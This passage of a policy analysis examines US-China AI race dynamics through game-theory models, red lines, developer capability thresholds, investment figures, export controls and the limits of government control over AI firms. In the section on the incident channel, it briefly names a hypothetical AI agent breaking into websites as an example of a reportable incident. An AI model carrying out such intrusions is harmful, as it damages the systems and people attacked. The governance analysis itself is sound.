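| A pushes, B holds | 0.075, −0.125 | 0.05, −0.15 |
| A holds, B pushes | −0.125, 0.075 | −0.15, 0.05 |
| Both push | −0.05, −0.05 | −0.25, −0.25 |

In the safer race, pushing is the better reply whatever the rival does. It brings 0.075 instead of 0 if the rival holds, and −0.05 instead of −0.125 if the rival pushes. Yet both sides would be better off if both held, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Joint pushing carries a seemingly bearable 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each month, which accumulates to about 26 per cent over 60 months (1 − 0.995^60). Neither side would have gained by backing down alone in any of those months.

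The more dangerous race is a game of chicken. A side should push if the rival holds, because 0.05 is better than 0, and hold if the rival pushes, because −0.15 is better than −0.25. Each side can back down in any month, so it faces that choice sixty times in five years. If both leave the choice to chance, as the drivers did, each pushes in one month out of three. The risk then averages 0.5 per cent a month, the same as when one side always pushes and the other always gives way. In both cases, the risk over five years is 26 per cent. If neither side ever yields, it is 78 per cent.

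With these stakes, one percentage point of risk lowers a side's expected payoff by 0.1, which is what a month's lead is worth. A side therefore gains by pushing whenever its push adds less than one point of risk, whether its rival holds or pushes. The month is a game of chicken only if the first push adds less than one point and the second adds more. If every push adds the same amount, chicken never arises, because both sides push when that amount is below one point and both hold when it is above.

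One side pushing alone can also create most of the danger. Suppose one side's push adds 1.5 points of danger and both sides pushing adds 2 in total. Each side then prefers to hold if the other holds and to push if the other pushes. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Nerve doesn't help here, because each side needs only to be confident that the other will hold.

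The dilemma would exist even if each side made one choice for the whole five years. Pushing alone would bring a lead worth 6 at an expected loss of about 1.4, and pushing would still be the better reply. Dividing the race into months makes it harder to respond. Suppose B holds while A pushes, and B loses 0.125 each month. B could stop A by sabotage, but would lose 1 by doing so. No single month's loss justifies the sabotage, though after eight months B has lost just as much. A government that looked ahead would act in the first month, but it would have to be sure that A meant to go on, and it would be taking a grave step in response to a trivial one.

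The model simplifies the race considerably. A lead is worth the same every month, whereas a real lead accumulates and may become decisive late in the race. Both sides know the risks exactly and see each other's moves. Better AI has no value except as a lead, and safety research never makes a push less dangerous. Each side is a single decision-maker, with no companies to persuade or restrain.

### How small steps can build trust

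Small steps can also make restraint easier. Schelling gave the example of two people who each promise a large sum to charity if the other gives the same. Whoever pays first may end up paying alone. If they split their gifts into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith without risking more than one payment.

The two sides in the safer monthly race could do something similar. Each could hold until the other pushed, and then push every month after that. A side that broke the arrangement would gain 0.075 in the first month and lose 0.05 in every later month. If it values next month at a fraction d of this month, it gains nothing overall by breaking the arrangement when 0.05 × d / (1 − d) is at least 0.075, which means a d of about 0.6 or more. Few governments would value next month at less than 60 per cent of this one.

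The arrangement weakens if cheating takes long to detect. If the rival needed a year to notice, the cheat would collect the gain for twelve months before the punishment began, and d would have to be about 0.96. The arrangement weakens even more if both sides know when the race will end. In the last month neither side has any later punishment to fear, so both push. Once both know this, neither has a reason to hold in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Step-by-step restraint is therefore most promising while nobody knows when a decisive breakthrough will end the race.

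### The suicide region

The finance scholar David Tan models that final stretch in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026; model first circulated in December 2025). In his model, two sides are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does.

Deployment costs I. With probability π, the AGI does what its makers intend, and in the simplest case the first side to deploy takes its whole value, V. With probability 1 − π it doesn't, and each side suffers a catastrophe that costs it D. The expected payoffs are:

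- for the side that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other side, −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares leading with following. A side prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I / π, however large D is. Deployment is worth its risks only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because each side deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so.

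Suppose I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 10. Each side will rush to deploy once V passes 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 12. If V is 6, the leader's expected payoff is −3 and the follower's is −5. If D rises to 100, each side still rushes once V passes 2, but the break-even value rises to 102. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without deterring either side.

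Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that can retaliate after an attack is fairly safe if it waits, so a government considering a first strike compares the danger of war with survival, and the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious. In the AGI race, a side that waits while its rival deploys suffers the same catastrophe if the AGI goes wrong, and loses the race if it goes right.

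In Tan's model, the chance of safe AGI grows with the time developers spend on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent and λ is the rate of learning. If λ were 0.2 a year, π would be 18 per cent after one year, 63 per cent after five and 86 per cent after ten. Waiting together would therefore greatly reduce the danger, although a side that waited alone would gain no protection.

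The cancellation also depends on assuming that at least one side will deploy. If neither did, both would get 0, which is better than the −3 the leader expects in the example. The two sides would then be in a stag hunt, where mutual restraint is one equilibrium. Tan acknowledges a related result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the choice before a race begins and find that restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's model starts later, when each side treats the other's acceleration as given, so his conclusion holds only if leaders have stopped believing that the rival might hold back.

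A side that thinks its safety work is better than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, equal to D times the difference between its own probability of safe AGI and its rival's. In the example, if a side puts its own probability at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, the extra reason is worth 1, enough to offset the whole cost of deployment. That side would be willing to deploy AGI even if it had no economic value, just to keep the rival from going first.

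Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while neither side can deploy, then to set off a sprint when the lagging side learns that its rival almost can. He also doubts that a limited disaster would stop the rivals, because the winner would still take everything. His result depends most on this winner-take-all assumption, which those who expect AI to spread quickly reject. If the follower could count on 40 per cent of the value, the rush in the example would begin at 10 instead of 2, and it would never begin if the two sides shared the value equally.

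### Whether a red line has to be sharp

An intelligence recursion is the leading candidate for a red line under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja define the recursion as "fully autonomous" research, unlike today's AI-assisted work. The word "fully" gives the line some of the simplicity of "no gas", since people either take part in the research or they don't.

A developer could wade in gradually, like Schelling's child. It could keep one engineer to approve the machines' decisions, then let the engineer approve them in batches, and claim throughout that a human was in charge. MIRI expects the speed-up AI gives AI researchers to grow smoothly, so no particular month would look like the start of a recursion. Developers also improve models considerably after training, by tuning them further and adding software that lets them work on long tasks, so a model that tested below the line may cross it later.

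Smooth growth in one measure can still produce a jump in another. If AI took over 90 per cent of research work and did it instantly, the remaining 10 per cent would limit the speed-up to ten times. At 99 per cent the limit would be a hundred times, and at 100 per cent human labour would no longer limit it. The final step to full automation could therefore cause a jump in research speed, although the need for computing time to run experiments would make the jump smaller.

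Even a real break might come too late to be useful. MIRI objects that a recursion is the last moment at which a rival could react. The breakout time, which is how long a state would need to get from permitted activity to the forbidden capability, might be very short. A state might be using AI to write software, which everybody allows, and soon afterwards have a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. If that proves too short, they propose earlier lines, supported by inspections, that leave a wider margin.

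Hendrycks and Khoja defend leaving the line imprecise partly by pointing to the American threat to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody has defined "sufficiently", but no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. The two think that if talks failed to clarify a vague line, the rival would see from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. They accept that a line can be too vague, and think a rival would learn nothing useful from a threat tied to "AGI".

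The power grid is a weaker precedent than it looks. Rivals may have left it alone for reasons unrelated to nuclear threats, such as having no cause to attack. The uncertainty is also different. When a cyberattack blacks out a city, everyone knows that something has happened and is unsure only how harsh the response will be. With research automation, the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened. Legal standards such as "reasonable" work because a court eventually applies them, and rival governments have no court. Ambiguity may well discourage a rival from going far beyond a line, but it gives the rival little reason not to take the next small step.

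### Response levels and limits on use

Chinese analysts have also questioned the idea of a single line. Liu Chong directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. On 28 September 2026, days after the American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold talks on AI, he published an article on how the two countries should begin them. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, which cites the South China Morning Post, Liu thinks AI changes too fast for a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe. He wants the two countries to track the risks as they change and set a level of response for each degree of risk.

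The two sides would need common terms for the levels. Liu wants them to agree on how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its core technology or adopt the other's AI policy. He hopes for a minimum of cooperation that would continue even if competition intensified.

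Graduated levels partly counter salami tactics, because a government can credibly respond to a small step with a small measure. In the monthly model, sabotage that lowered B's payoff by 1 was out of proportion to a loss of 0.125, but a protest or a demand for information that lowered it by 0.05 would not be. However, a scale with several levels has several boundaries, and a rival can creep up to each of them. Liu's question about when to stop training is the same red-line problem at the top of the scale.

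His proposal isn't a settled view even within CICIR. Li Yan, who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in September 2026 that healthy competition should have rules that cap its intensity or draw red lines. Her essay, *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, calls for these rules to be multilateral, so that they would bind countries beyond the two leading ones.

Limits on what AI may do are easier to recognise than limits on how capable it may become. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals from two members of a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese specialists. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start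 an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The two governments could build on the agreement Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The rule "No machine may launch a nuclear weapon" is about as clear as "no gas". Jiang still wants both countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control", because each could use the phrase for a different amount of machine autonomy. A country could respect all these limits and still train more capable models as fast as it liked, so the limits would make the race less dangerous without giving anyone a reason to stop.

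The two presidents have since moved a little further in this direction. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The US treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record adds little detail. A few days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower AI development.

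### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies already publish lines of their own, called capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking or designing pathogens, at which a developer promises extra precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 edition, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. That edition committed OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

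In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In August it paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra, when it could not yet rule out that the model would reach the Critical level. On 1 September, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *Path to Astra*, Astra became its first model at that level. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. It limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

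The episode shows that a company can name a threshold in advance, decide that a model has crossed it and act differently as a result. This counts against the view that AI capabilities are too vague for any threshold to work. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, tested the model and chose the response, and most of the response concerned who could use which abilities. A rival government would have had little reason to see this as backing down, because an American company now had a model with Critical hacking skills and was offering a restricted version to customers.

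Thresholds for specific abilities also leave gaps. Cybersecurity skill suits a threshold because testers can check whether a model breaks into a system. The ability to speed up AI research, which matters most to those who fear recursive self-improvement, is much harder to test in advance because it emerges over months of work by people and machines together.

### Evidence for a usable stopping point

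Researchers could adapt Schelling's New York question to test whether a focal point for AI exists. They could ask American and Chinese officials and engineers, without letting them confer, at which step a rival's project ought to stop. If most of them named the same step, the two governments could build on it. If the answers varied widely, the governments would have to negotiate any stopping point.

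A related exercise could test whether a proposed line resists salami tactics. Evaluators from both countries would read a series of files on an imaginary project, each describing a slightly more advanced stage, and mark the first one that crossed the line. With a usable line, they would mark nearly the same file. If their choices were spread over a dozen files, a developer could advance through those stages while the two sides argued.

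Measuring how much each generation of models speeds up AI research would help settle the dispute over recursion. If each generation speeds up research only a little more than the previous one, a line at full automation will be hard to see. If the pace jumps when the last human tasks are automated, the line is more natural than its critics allow. However, the clearest measurements might arrive only after a recursion had started.

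If a developer or a government stopped at a threshold it had published beforehand while its rival was still moving, and the rival responded to this as a concession, that would be stronger evidence than any exercise. Astra's designation doesn't meet that standard, because the release went ahead.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is a more modest test. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental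 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Reporting an accident is a much smaller commitment than stopping a programme, so if the two governments can't agree on when to notify each other, they are unlikely to agree on when to stop training a model.

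## Whether investment can be told from escalation

Without an agreed stopping point, each government has to judge its rival's intentions from what the rival builds and buys. A naval blockade is hard to mistake for ordinary business, but a data centre can switch within a day from running a bank's customer service to helping design a cyberweapon, without the building looking any different.

### The security dilemma

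In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built one, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if only it did. If both built railways, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

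The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, cites the memorandum as evidence that officials rank their options this way. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. States can seldom protect themselves without alarming other states, so two states can face a security dilemma even if neither wants to fight.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and partly on whether states can tell offensive steps from defensive ones. Jervis argues that being able to tell them apart "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, get some warning of an attack because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first, and have an obvious class of weapons to ban.

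Diplomats between the world wars found it hard to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Even anti-aircraft weapons, which can be used only when enemy aircraft come within range, made Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel possible by covering the battlefield. Sir John Simon, an interwar British foreign secretary, replied to the sceptics that many cases are still clear even if the line is blurred. Forts are the best example, since they can keep an army out but can't be used to invade.

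Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that if defence has the advantage, every state will buy defensive weapons whatever its plans, so buying them reveals little. A peaceful state then has to make large concessions to prove its motives. He concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

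### Chips, data centres and general-purpose models

It is harder to tell investment from escalation with AI than with most weapons. The same advanced chip can train a translation system or one that plans air strikes. Like a fort, a data centre can't move, but its products travel over a network. Its location also doesn't reveal who uses it. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, American rules forbid direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but don't stop those companies from using such chips remotely. A model that finds software flaws helps the software's owner fix them and an attacker exploit them.

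AI's versatility is the main reason scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). They accept that it could include an arms race in military uses of AI. Rivals can recognise an armed drone as a weapon, but an AI model is harder to classify because the same one may help design the drone and write code for an online shop.

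Commercial value is a more useful test than mobility. Jervis observed that new transport facilities alarm rivals more when they have no commercial value, because the only remaining explanation is military. By that standard, a data centre that serves paying customers should cause less alarm than a large state-funded one with no customers, built under a mountain.

Some safety measures would fail the test. The limits on Astra, for example, left OpenAI with a powerful hacking capability that it was not selling on the open market. A foreign intelligence service could see that as a sensible precaution or as stockpiling. Stronger protection against theft is just as ambiguous, because it also makes a project harder to sabotage.

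### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what later researchers did with them. If x and y are the arms of countries A and B, the model is:

- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = lx − by + h

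The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms grow. In A's equation, k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, a measures the burden of A's own arms, and g stands for A's motives for arming that don't depend on B's arms. Richardson called the burden "fatigue" and the separate motives "grievance". The letters l, b and h are the corresponding terms for B.

Suppose the two countries are identical, with a and g both equal to 1. Each country's arms then settle at g / (a − k). If neither reacts to the other, so k is 0, each settles at 1. If k is 0.5, each settles at 2, and if k is 0.9, at 10. Once k reaches 1, their arms never settle and keep growing. A slightly more nervous reaction therefore adds far more arms when k is close to a than when k is low.

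To apply this to AI, let x and y be American and Chinese AI spending. The reaction term k measures how much American spending responds to China's, a reflects the strain on company finances, and g includes commercial demand. If k is large, the spending looks like an arms race, but if g accounts for most of it, the two countries are investing in the same profitable technology at the same time.

Growth alone can't show whether spending is investment or escalation. Richardson saw military spending rise exponentially before the First World War and took this as support for his model, but Smith points out that purely internal causes can produce the same curve. Suppose spending on both sides grows by 82 per cent a year, a continuous rate of 0.6. With g left out, that growth could come from a reaction of 0.6 and no burden, or from no reaction and a burden of −0.6. A negative burden would mean that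 spending pays for itself and encourages more.

Decades of statistical work have found only limited support for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit one between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson's model is more useful for listing possible causes of AI spending than for measuring them.

### What the spending figures show

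The table shows capital spending (money spent on buildings and equipment) and free cash flow (the cash the business brings in, minus that spending) for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 |
| Tencent | 12.1 | −10.3 |
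| Alibaba | 7.5 | −5.1 |

The four American companies spent $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Tencent and Alibaba together spent just under a tenth as much. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the American companies' planned spending for all of 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Most of the American figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The Chinese figures are converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate in Alibaba's results as reported in 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

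American companies are unlikely to be reacting mainly to Chinese spending, because their own spending has grown by much more. Alibaba's quarterly spending rose by 19 billion yuan in a year. Tencent's 81.4 billion yuan, reported in City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, was about 62 billion above its average quarter in 2025. Together these increases come to roughly $12 billion, while the four American companies added $94 billion. If Chinese spending were the cause, each extra dollar of it would have had to prompt nearly eight American dollars. Amazon, Microsoft and the others are more plausibly reacting to one another and to their customers. Richardson's equations could describe that contest too, with companies in place of countries.

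American companies might still be reacting to what Chinese models can do, which may not closely match how much Chinese companies spend. Chinese companies could also be reacting to American ones. Tencent spent more in that quarter than in all of 2025, and Tencent and Google each put about 40 per cent of their quarterly revenue into AI infrastructure. But Alibaba attributed its own increase to customer demand, more expensive chip components, the extra processors that AI agents need, and the timing of purchases. These reasons are commercial, but companies have an incentive to give shareholders such reasons whatever else is behind the spending.

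Revenue growth gives the commercial explanation more support. Amazon's quarterly cloud revenue grew by 39 per cent over the year, to $46 billion. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose by 48 per cent while Microsoft's capital spending rose by about 30 per cent, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing revenue grew by 53 per cent and its capital spending by 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

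Even so, current revenue does not cover the cost of construction. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that five American companies, including Oracle, spent $31.8 billion more in a quarter than their operations generated. The companies are betting on future demand, and until it is clear whether that demand will arrive, their spending looks much like a strategic sprint. Cloud revenue is also an imperfect test. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba attributes part of its growth to AI labs that rent computing power to train and run models. Payments from a lab racing towards superintelligence would therefore look like ordinary commercial demand in these accounts.

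The burden term is also visible. Alphabet's shares fell 13 per cent after it reported its results. In a November survey of fund managers, 52 per cent expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies in general to spend more. Yet Alphabet expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion in 2026. If investors forced a cut, the race would slow without any government backing down.

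Spending also measures what goes into AI rather than what comes out. When chip components become more expensive, a company can spend more without getting more computing power. The totals include assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out ByteDance, Huawei and secret government projects. Lower spending doesn't always mean restraint, either. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion instead of the planned $50 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and Alibaba's spending fell by a quarter from the previous three months. An observer could have taken either case for a swerve, probably wrongly.

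### Chip export controls

Some government actions are easier to interpret than investment. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It said it wanted to stop China from using the technology for weapons programmes, military decision-making and human rights abuses. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and China filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization that December.

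Each account has some basis. Weapons laboratories and online shops use the same chips, so a broad limit on chips for one also restricts the other. Rendall and colleagues cite looser American rules, such as permission for Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which don't fit an all-out attempt to hold China back. But Anthropic has called for tighter controls to lock in an American lead, which is much closer to the purpose Beijing suspects.

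In Richardson's terms, export controls are meant to increase the rival's burden, but they may also increase its grievance. Alibaba's plans illustrate the first effect. In September 2026 the company said it would expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. Two months later its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said changes in computing policy around the world might lead it to lower its long-term targets and investment. He also said new export controls on computing power would affect its products in 2027, and forecast cloud growth of 30 to 45 per cent that year. But Alibaba is also counting on more chips from its own design unit, T-Head, in 2027 and 2028. Controls can therefore slow a rival for a while and still give it a reason to become independent.

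### Distillation and access to models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its models through more than 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) treats the episode as a sign of how easily AI knowledge spreads, but it looks like theft to the company whose model is copied.

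DeepSeek had responded to a similar suspicion involving OpenAI's models in its 2025 paper on its reasoning model, R1. It acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't deliberately added such material in the final stage of pre-training. That response covered only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't answer Anthropic's charge.

Studying a competitor's product is normal in the technology industry. Meta, for example, reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. The false accounts are more suspicious because, as Jervis notes, weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. But a company that only wanted to get around a supplier's terms of service would also hide its identity. Neither the number of exchanges nor the secrecy shows whether a government was involved.

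The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 withheld a capability instead of copying one. Cutting off foreign users can protect a model from theft or misuse or reserve a useful tool for one country, and the two look the same to people who have lost access. By the commercial test the suspension is alarming, since a supplier that turns away paying customers must have a non-commercial reason. A government that wanted to reassure foreigners could publish the conditions for restoring access and apply them to domestic users too.

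### Aggression or rhetoric

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend sabotage as self-defence, argue that rivals could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which goes further than calling AI investment ambiguous. Arbel and Tokson take nearly the opposite view. Like Rendall and colleagues, they think talk of a race may help create one, and they expect each country to see the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent.

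Much of this dispute depends on what Jervis calls the cost of being exploited, meaning what a state loses if it holds back and its rival doesn't. A state can wait for clearer evidence if it can survive being cheated; otherwise it has to act on the first ambiguous sign. American officials had the same argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

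Arbel and Tokson argue that falling behind in AI does little harm, because leads don't last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. They acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades. They also accept that an intelligence recursion could produce a durable lead, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, if its growth were exponential, but they doubt that it would be. Today's spending figures can't be used to determine whether a lead in AI would last.

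Customer demand and competition between companies can explain most of the investment so far, so "aggression" describes it poorly. Even an intelligence recursion wouldn't by itself show that anyone was seeking dominance, since a company might automate its research to beat its competitors. A rival government could still be right to fear the result, because a security dilemma doesn't require an aggressor. But a government that assumes hostile intent will be slower to look for an arrangement that makes both sides safer.

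Some of the rhetoric about an AI race serves domestic purposes. American politicians and lobbyists have cited the race with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. But rhetoric can also be evidence of intent. The White House's AI Action Plan explicitly lists global dominance in AI as a goal, so a Chinese analyst doesn't have to infer that ambition from the number of data centres.

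The source of future funding may reveal more than its size. In the first nine months of 2026, the four big American companies invested $496.7 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash their operations produced, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Further growth will probably need more outside money. The commercial explanation remains plausible if private lenders and shareholders provide it, but rivals will have much better grounds for seeing the investment as escalation if those investors refuse and governments pay for capacity that has few customers.

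## Who can back down when private firms set the pace

The game of chicken assumes that each side has a single decision-maker who can back down. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy could send the navy to sea and put off an air strike, and Khrushchev could order his ships to turn back. In the AI race, no American official decides when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI trains its next model.

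### One leader and several companies

Kennedy commanded his whole side, so he could make threats knowing he had the forces to carry them out and strike bargains that his own government would keep. On 27 October his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, and they did.

A government can't count on controlling the pace of AI development when private firms do the work. Suppose Washington asked five companies to pause, and each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing whatever the others did. The chance that all five would stop is only 33 per cent (0.8^5). Real companies watch one another, so it is more likely that nearly all of them stop, or that one refuses and the rest soon resume. A president also can't pressure Beijing by threatening to speed up American AI if the companies are already going as fast as they can, and can't offer to slow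 it down without their consent or a law.

Presidents have made private industry back down before. In April 1962, six months before the missile crisis, US Steel raised its prices and most of its large competitors followed. Kennedy denounced them in public, his officials opened an antitrust inquiry, and the Pentagon steered orders towards firms that had held their prices. The companies withdrew the increases within three days. Competition also helped Kennedy, because Inland Steel refused to join the increase and the others would have lost customers to it. Competition would work against a pause on AI training, because any firm that refused to join would gain on those that stopped.

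### Audience costs

Leaders can also bind themselves by making threats in public. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon explained this through audience costs, the votes or reputation leaders lose at home if they back down from a public threat. A bluffing leader would rather avoid these losses, so a public threat is more believable than a private one.

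In the chicken table, a leader who backs down alone loses 1, and each leader loses 10 in a crash. If a leader who has made a public threat would lose another 4 at home by retreating, the loss from backing down alone rises to 5. When both leaders are in this position and leave the choice to chance, each drives straight one time in six, and they crash about 3 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. If the loss at home exceeds 9, retreat is worse than a crash and the leader will never swerve. In Fearon's model the loss at home grows as a crisis continues, so a long enough crisis reaches a point after which neither side will yield.

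Kennedy felt the pressure himself. He had warned publicly in September 1962 against offensive missiles in Cuba, and on the first day of the crisis he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. He later kept his agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey secret, which spared him some of the political damage of conceding.

Researchers disagree about how much audience costs matter. In a survey experiment that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and then retreated than of one who stayed out from the start. The historian Marc Trachtenberg looked for the effect in about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that it decided any of them.

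AI companies have audiences too, and their staff may be the most powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. But researchers who want to work on the most advanced models could just as easily leave a company that slows down.

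Investors' reaction to a pause is harder to judge. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. Eleven days later Amodei announced a delay in training the next model, and the shares rose 16 per cent that day, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. MSCI was adding the company to its indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. They may have had reason to like it, because a slower pace suits the companies when each new model costs so much more than the last, as the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues in comments cited by UA.News. If he is right, a company gives up little by pausing, and a rival learns little from the pause about how much the company is willing to give up.

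Amodei reports a similar but less regular effect among customers, who can also switch to a competitor when a promised model doesn't arrive.

In Fearon's account, voters punish a leader for retreating from a threat, which makes the leader hold firm. But an AI company's public promises are mostly promises of caution, so any punishment from its audience would be for pressing ahead. In principle, this could make a promise to pause believable if the punishment for breaking it were severe enough.

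### Imperfect control in 1962

Kennedy and Khrushchev each had less control over their own side than a single driver has over a car. On 27 October a Soviet missile battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet generals on the island had given the order without Moscow's approval. Kennedy's advisers, who didn't know this, suspected that Khrushchev was deliberately escalating.

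On the same day, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow. One of the submarine's crew said the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, told his men to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him, though other accounts are less dramatic.

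These episodes make a crisis leader's position look more like that of a government facing AI firms, but the two still differ. The generals in Cuba exceeded their orders, but they still answered to a chain of command. Moscow rebuked them and told them not to fire on American aircraft again, and when Khrushchev ordered the missiles home, Soviet troops packed them up. An AI company that trains a larger model against a president's wishes isn't disobeying anyone unless a law or a lawful order forbids it.

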